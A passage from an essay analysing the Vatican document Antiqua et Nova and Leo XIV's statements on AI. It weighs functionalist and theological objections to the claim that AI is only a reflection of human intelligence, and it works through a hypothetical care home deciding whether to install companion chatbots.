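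None of this affects the portrait reading. In footnote 40, the dicasteries describe creativity as offering "an original viewpoint on reality", and they hold that its full realization depends on a "personal subjectivity", meaning someone who has that viewpoint. By this standard, even a brilliant new theorem doesn't make Claude creative in the full sense. But if no achievement by an AI could count against the portrait reading, then people who accept it shouldn't cite chatbots' mistakes as evidence for it.

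The Riemann proof illustrates one distinction that the dicasteries take from Aquinas, between reasoning in steps and grasping a truth. Computers have verified every step, but people don't yet grasp the whole. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, still reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Whether Claude grasped the argument is disputable and depends on what grasping is.

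### The functionalist objection

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. On their view, a system that did everything a mind does would be a mind, just as anything that keeps time is a clock, whether it uses springs or quartz. If they are right, the reading of AI as only a portrait of humanity fails. They would reject the distinction in paragraph 12, where Antiqua et Nova credits AI with sophisticated abilities to perform tasks "but not the ability to think".

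Functionalists could also complain that the dicasteries have described them inaccurately. In paragraph 11, Antiqua et Nova objects to judging a system by its responses "regardless of how those responses are generated". That is a fair criticism of the Turing Test, but most functionalists care a good deal about how a system produces its answers. They can deny that a system thinks if it only looks up replies in an enormous list, however convincing those replies are. They also don't have to believe that every function of the mind can be fully quantified, which is how footnote 10 describes their view. A functionalist can respond to the claim that AGI would be merely functional by saying that the human mind is too.

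Searle offered the best-known reply to functionalism. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions and receive sensible answers, yet the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Many functionalists respond that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and symbols understands Chinese. Philosophers have disagreed about this since 1980.

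Whether a simulation falls short of the real thing depends on what is being simulated. Simulating a sum produces a real sum, whereas simulating a storm makes nobody wet. If Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis by only simulating reasoning, the proof would be just as good. Empathy seems closer to the storm. Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 61 that AI can simulate empathetic responses but cannot genuinely experience empathy. A widow may find comfort in a chatbot's message, but if the chatbot has no experiences, it felt nothing for her. The case for a difference in kind between the simulation and the real thing is therefore stronger for empathy than for thinking, provided that AI has no experiences. Antiqua et Nova assumes that it has none, and a functionalist would ask what justifies that assumption.

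The wording of Antiqua et Nova causes a further difficulty. Paragraph 32 includes moral discernment and authentic relationships among the things AI "cannot currently" replicate. If AI is a different kind of thing, "currently" is a strange word to use, because the limit would be permanent. Perhaps "replicate" refers only to results. AI might one day give moral advice as sound as a wise priest's, and the dicasteries could accept this while reserving moral responsibility for human beings. This reading works for discernment but not for relationships, because paragraph 63 states without any time limit that AI can only simulate them. The most likely explanation is loose drafting by people who did not want to forecast the technology. The argument doesn't need the word "currently", which invites readers to expect that a later model might overcome these limits.

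### Images of God and images of people

Another objection comes from within the Christian tradition, which holds that human beings are derivative too. Genesis calls them God's image, and Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 25 that human intelligence "reflects the Divine Intelligence". If people have high dignity as reflections of God, being a reflection is not enough to make AI pale. Being a copy of a copy is not enough either, because early Christian writers such as Athanasius taught that Christ is God's true image and that God made people after that image, and they thought this elevated people.

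The dicasteries can answer that God can give life and the craftsman in the Book of Wisdom cannot, so it doesn't matter how closely the work resembles its maker. This answer is consistent, but it requires the belief that God gives people something that no amount of training could produce in an AI.

Theologians disagree about what in human beings makes them God's image. Augustine, whom *Antiqua et Nova* quotes in footnote 16, identified it with reason, so a machine that reasons poses a problem for his account. The biblical scholar Gerhard von Rad connected it with the task of ruling the earth on God's behalf, and *Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 104 that people are already ceding control of the earth's resources to machines. Barth understood it as a relationship with God and with other people. AI's performance matters least on Barth's account, because a machine could not earn a relationship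 with God by doing well at a task.

Amo Usanos and Farrugia also favour a more dynamic and relational account of the image of God. They note that the early Church Fathers, reading Genesis in Greek, took "image" and "likeness" as distinct ideas, while in Hebrew the two phrases simply stand side by side. In *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 document on the Church in the modern world, they find a call to live as God's image, which people fulfil over time through work and love. On this account, the image of God is not a list of abilities, so AI cannot acquire it by gaining more of them.

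Some theologians think that *Antiqua et Nova* draws the line between nature and machine too sharply, a complaint made in an essay in the National Catholic Reporter. Amo Usanos and Farrugia examine the same issue using postphenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies how tools shape what people perceive and do. They observe that the Council treated technology as an object outside the person, for humanity to use. The metaphor of a reflection has the same limitation, since a mirror does not change the person in front of it. In paragraph 60 of the document, however, the dicasteries fear that children used to chatbots will come to see their teachers as mere dispensers of information. People and their machines are evidently less separate than a face and its reflection, which is a good reason to drop the metaphor. But this does not show that people and machines are the same kind of thing,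 since years of practice change a pianist's hands and ears without enabling the piano to hear.

Leo XIV keeps the distinction between human intelligence and AI but is more cautious about saying what AI is. As Amo Usanos and Farrugia read him, he admits in paragraph 98 that it is difficult to form a clear concept of AI's nature, and in paragraph 99 he seems to treat AI as imitating human intelligence without equating the two. Calling AI an imitation claims less than calling it a "pale reflection", since an imitation can be better or worse than the original. He also thinks well of what engineers can do, writing in paragraph 111 that innovation can be "a human form of participation in the divine act of creation". On this view, an AI system, like a cathedral, can owe something to God through the people who made it without being an image of God.

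## The heart and its wisdom as the guide for technology

In paragraph 107, Antiqua et Nova contrasts the lifeless idol with the human heart. In the Bible and in Catholic usage, the heart is the centre of a person, where thought, will and feeling meet, and where people encounter God. This is broader than the everyday English sense, in which the heart is for feeling and the head is for thinking.

Most of this paragraph of *Antiqua et Nova* consists of four quotations. The first comes from *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's *Pastoral Constitution on the Church in the Modern World*. According to the Council, people surpass the material universe because they have an inner life. When a man enters his own heart, he finds God waiting, and there he decides his destiny. The Latin verb, *decernit*, means "decides", though an older English translation uses "discern", which suggests that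 God has already fixed the answer. The Council also recognises that people can choose badly in their hearts, since a few lines earlier it warns against letting the body serve "the evil inclinations of his heart".

The other three quotations come from *Dilexit nos* (Francis, 2024), Francis's fourth encyclical, which he published three months before *Antiqua et Nova*. It is about the love of Jesus's heart, and L'Osservatore Romano's *He Loved Us* (2024) presents it as a call to renew devotion, not as a text on technology. Francis goes back to Plato, who thought the impulses of reason and passion passed through veins that met in the heart. The anatomy is wrong, but Francis keeps the idea that human beings are "not simply a sum of different skills" and have a centre that gives those skills direction. On this account, an AI could keep acquiring human skills and still lack such a centre.

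*Antiqua et Nova* cites paragraph 18 of *Dilexit nos* for a link between knowing oneself and giving oneself to others. It cites paragraph 27 for the claim that only the heart can bring a whole person into "reverence and loving obedience before the Lord". An idolater gives the same reverence and obedience to an idol, so idolatry would start in the heart too. In the last quotation, from paragraph 25, God offers to treat each person "as a 'Thou,' always and forever".

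"Thou" is the old singular form of "you", which English speakers used with friends, children and God. The philosopher Martin Buber made it a technical term in 1923, when he contrasted the "Thou" we address with the "It" we use. The dicasteries capitalise "Thou" as they do "Other" in paragraph 105, which suggests a comparison. A lonely man makes a chatbot into an "Other" by the way he treats it. In paragraph 107, God offers to treat him as a "Thou" without his having to do anything first. God's offer is also lasting, whereas a company can shut down a chatbot overnight.

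The dicasteries believe that God is someone and AI is not, so nobody is speaking when a chatbot calls a man "you", however well its words fit him. That is their answer to a sceptic who might say that the chatbot calls him "you" every evening and God never has. It depends on whether anyone is speaking, not on how the conversation feels. An atheist thinks that neither God nor the chatbot is speaking, so for him only other people can be a Thou. Paragraph 18 of *Dilexit nos* directs believers to other people as well.

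### What wisdom of the heart is

In paragraphs 113 to 116, *Antiqua et Nova* names wisdom of the heart as the quality needed to guide technology. It takes the idea from Francis (2024), *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, a message dated 24 January 2024 for the Church's 58th World Day of Social Communications. Francis was thinking more of journalists and deepfakes than of chatbots, and he mentions that someone had already faked him. He defines wisdom of the heart as "the virtue that enables us to integrate the whole and its parts". He then adds four more pairs: decisions and their consequences, human greatness and weakness, past and future, and the individual and the community.

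*Antiqua et Nova* quotes the first two pairs and omits the other three, which makes the virtue sound like good planning. The omitted pairs involve something harder, such as a surgeon's awareness that she will one day be a patient.

Having a lot of information does not make anyone wise in this sense. In a footnote, Antiqua et Nova repeats Francis's remark that wisdom "is not born of quick searches on the internet". A son can read everything about his father's dementia and still not notice that he wants someone to sing to him. Cleverness is not enough either, since a virtue is a settled disposition to act well, and a clever son could cheat his father out of the house. In paragraph 116, the dicasteries measure a person by "the depth of their charity", not by knowledge.

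Ethical rules come closer to wisdom of the heart, but people have to write them before a case comes up. Wisdom includes recognizing which rule applies to a case, or that none does. Francis still asked for a binding international treaty on AI in the same message, but added that regulation is "of itself, not sufficient".

Francis calls this wisdom both a virtue and a gift of the Holy Spirit. That seems odd, because people acquire most virtues by practice. Aquinas combined the two by distinguishing two ways of judging rightly. People can reason well, or they can have a kind of kinship with what they are judging, as an honest woman may sense a swindle before she can explain it. He attributed the second kind of judgement to the gift. Francis doesn't discuss this distinction. He cites the Book of Wisdom, where wisdom seeks out people who already desire her, and 1 Kings 3:9, where the young King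 Solomon asks God for a listening heart. Solomon asks because he has a people to govern, and in the story that follows he has to use the gift to decide which of two women is a baby's mother.

Francis also writes that such wisdom "cannot be sought from machines", and *Antiqua et Nova* repeats this. One of his reasons is that machines store and correlate far more data than people do, but only human beings can make sense of it. The claim that AI makes sense of nothing has become hard to maintain since the mathematical proofs of 2026, unless "making sense" is defined to require a life in which the sense matters.

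His other reason, which has held up better, is that the people who ask live under an "illusion of omnipotence" and try to grasp by their own effort what they should receive from God. He traces this to Genesis 3, the story of Adam and Eve. A more capable machine would only strengthen that illusion.

Neither reason rules out asking a machine for advice, and Francis says that wisdom accompanies people who are willing to take advice. But no adviser, human or machine, can give someone a virtue. If a chatbot rightly advises a man to apologise to his brother, he still has to do it himself.

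### A care home chooses a chatbot

Antiqua et Nova asks in paragraph 108 that responsibility, values and conscience grow in proportion to power, a demand Francis made in 2015, drawing on the theologian Romano Guardini. Suppose the manager of a care home is thinking of putting a companion chatbot on every bedside table. The chatbots would give the home and the vendor a good deal of power, because they would hear what residents say at night and could persuade lonely people to do things. Before she considers whether the voice is pleasant, the manager needs to know who keeps the recordings and whether the vendor may use them to sell anything.

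Antiqua et Nova (paragraph 109) takes up a question from John Paul II's first encyclical (1979), whether progress makes people better, more responsible and "readier to give and to aid all". A care home's chatbot could fail that test even if residents love it, because their children, relieved that Mum has someone to talk to, might start visiting once a month instead of every Sunday. A chatbot that reminded a resident to ring her sister might have the opposite effect. The manager could count visits and calls before and after the chatbot is introduced.

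She would be unwise to decide for all forty at once. Antiqua et Nova says in paragraph 110 that people should judge each application in its own context, and warns that they cannot always predict its effects at the start. A blind retired teacher may enjoy having the newspaper read to him and arguing with the chatbot about it, but a woman with dementia may mistake the chatbot's voice for her late husband's.

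The dicasteries appeal to subsidiarity to settle who should judge. This Catholic principle holds that larger bodies should leave to smaller ones what the smaller ones can do for themselves. The teacher can decide about his own chatbot. The woman's family and the home have to decide for her, and probably only a regulator can make the vendor show whether it tested the product on people with dementia.

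Berdyaev, whom the dicasteries quote in paragraph 111, complained about people who blame machines for their troubles. He thought this humiliated them, and that "it is unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine". With AI, people can also transfer responsibility in advance, by letting the system decide. If a care home resident mentions chest pain to a chatbot one night and it keeps talking about the garden, the manager cannot blame the software, because it was her job to make sure a nurse would hear of it. Nor can the relatives blame the chatbot for loneliness that began when the home left only two people on duty at night.

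The French Catholic writer Georges Bernanos, in exile in Brazil in 1944, worried less about the number of machines than about people "accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give". Antiqua et Nova quotes him in paragraph 112. The residents are long past childhood, but after two years with a companion that never tires, sulks or arrives late, they may find human visitors hard work. A satisfaction survey would not detect this, because its scores would be highest once the residents had stopped wanting anything the companion could not give.

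Antiqua et Nova says that how we use AI to include the most vulnerable is a measure of our humanity (para. 116). In this care home, the most vulnerable person may be a man who has no visitors and whose speech is too slurred for the chatbot to recognize, rather than the woman with dementia, who has a daughter nearby. If the home pays for the chatbots by cutting the night staff, he loses the only company he had.

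These questions would probably lead the manager to a limited trial. She would forbid imitations of dead relatives, name a nurse to receive alerts, keep the current staff and stop the trial if visits fell. But the questions can point to different answers. Another resident, who has no family, might gladly accept what paragraph 63 calls a "lifeless image" of a relationship, because otherwise he would have only the television. The dicasteries do not say whether Bernanos's fear should outweigh this man's relief, so the manager has to judge.

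### Is this too vague?

Another manager could ask the same questions and refuse the chatbots. A law has to give similar answers to everyone, so wisdom of the heart is a poor basis for one. A designer who wants to know whether a chatbot may tell a resident "I missed you" will not get an answer from it either. The dicasteries could fairly reply that they never offered a procedure for making decisions, and that people need a virtue where no procedure can settle the question. But this concedes that definite answers have to come from elsewhere in Catholic teaching, such as the demand in paragraph 100 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

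The pope has since supplied some of these answers in terms that lawmakers can use. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October, Leo XIV (2026) said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

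Leo also said that a reliable system which serves people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. A care-home manager who applied this would prefer a less powerful but more predictable chatbot. Citing paragraphs 97 and 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo added that people are responsible for guiding and changing AI's applications and, when necessary, for rejecting them. A manager who refuses the chatbots may therefore be acting responsibly too.

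Leo also applied Berdyaev's moral point to the law. "Machines are tools, not persons", he said, as translated in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". If the chatbot in the care home were legally a person, the vendor might tell a grieving family that the chatbot was liable and the company was not.

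Companies are already legal persons, though, and this often helps victims, because a company has money and a registered address. A legislature could require an AI with legal personhood to carry insurance. Leo could answer that a company also has directors, who can go to prison. His warning is a stronger argument against using personhood to shield the people behind the machine than against giving AI rights because it might be able to suffer. Supporters of such rights dispute his claim in paragraph 99 of the encyclical that AI systems have no experiences and do not feel joy or pain.

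### Does it depend on faith?

Antiqua et Nova is openly religious in its aims. Paragraph 111 calls the challenges of a technological society "ultimately spiritual in nature", and paragraph 117 calls for technological progress to be directed towards the "Paschal Mystery", meaning Christ's death and resurrection. If the manager is an atheist, she cannot share that goal, but she can still ask who keeps the recordings and whether families visit less, and she can share Bernanos's fear.

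She may disagree with the dicasteries about what counts as "better", since the first item on John Paul's list is being "more mature spiritually". The dicasteries hold that the man with slurred speech matters as much as the retired teacher because God made both of them in his image. She would give a different reason, perhaps a theory of human rights. She and the dicasteries could still agree to keep the night staff.

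The Vatican evidently finds this kind of agreement useful. Its Pontifical Academy for Life organised the October meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a secular group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Catholic Culture reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's chairman, took part.

### Hearts or institutions

Antiqua et Nova assigns duties to companies, governments and international organisations (paragraph 110), but it calls wisdom of the heart the gift that "humanity needs most" for dealing with AI (paragraph 114). A response based only on individual virtue would suit AI companies, because a care assistant with a good heart cannot audit a language model and a resident cannot renegotiate the vendor's terms.

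In October, Leo gave priority to institutions instead. He said that people already know many of the ethical principles for AI and now need institutions, especially international ones, to apply them, which he called perhaps the most urgent challenge. *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes his request for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". People should be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm. In the care home, this could mean an inspector who can demand the vendor's test results and an office where the woman's daughter can complain. His proposal answers the objection better than anything in *Antiqua et Nova*, partly because it doesn't require people to become wiser before institutions can act.

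Still, if people know the principles but do not apply them, something other than ignorance is stopping them. Leo XIV told the scientists that we recognise the direction we should take but are not doing enough to move forward. Francis would have looked for the obstacle in the heart. Tornielli (2024), the Vatican's editorial director, finds hope in *Dilexit nos* that a world marked by war, consumerism and the inhumane use of technology "can change beginning with the heart".

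An economist would first point out that a chief executive who has a change of heart and slows down may lose customers to a rival who has not. Only a rule that binds both removes that problem, but legislators have to want such a rule before they pass it. Leo seems to want change both in people's hearts and in the law. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers guidance to Catholic lawmakers as they address AI*, he told the lawmakers that the world needs human intelligence "enlightened by wisdom" and "political authority guided by conscience".
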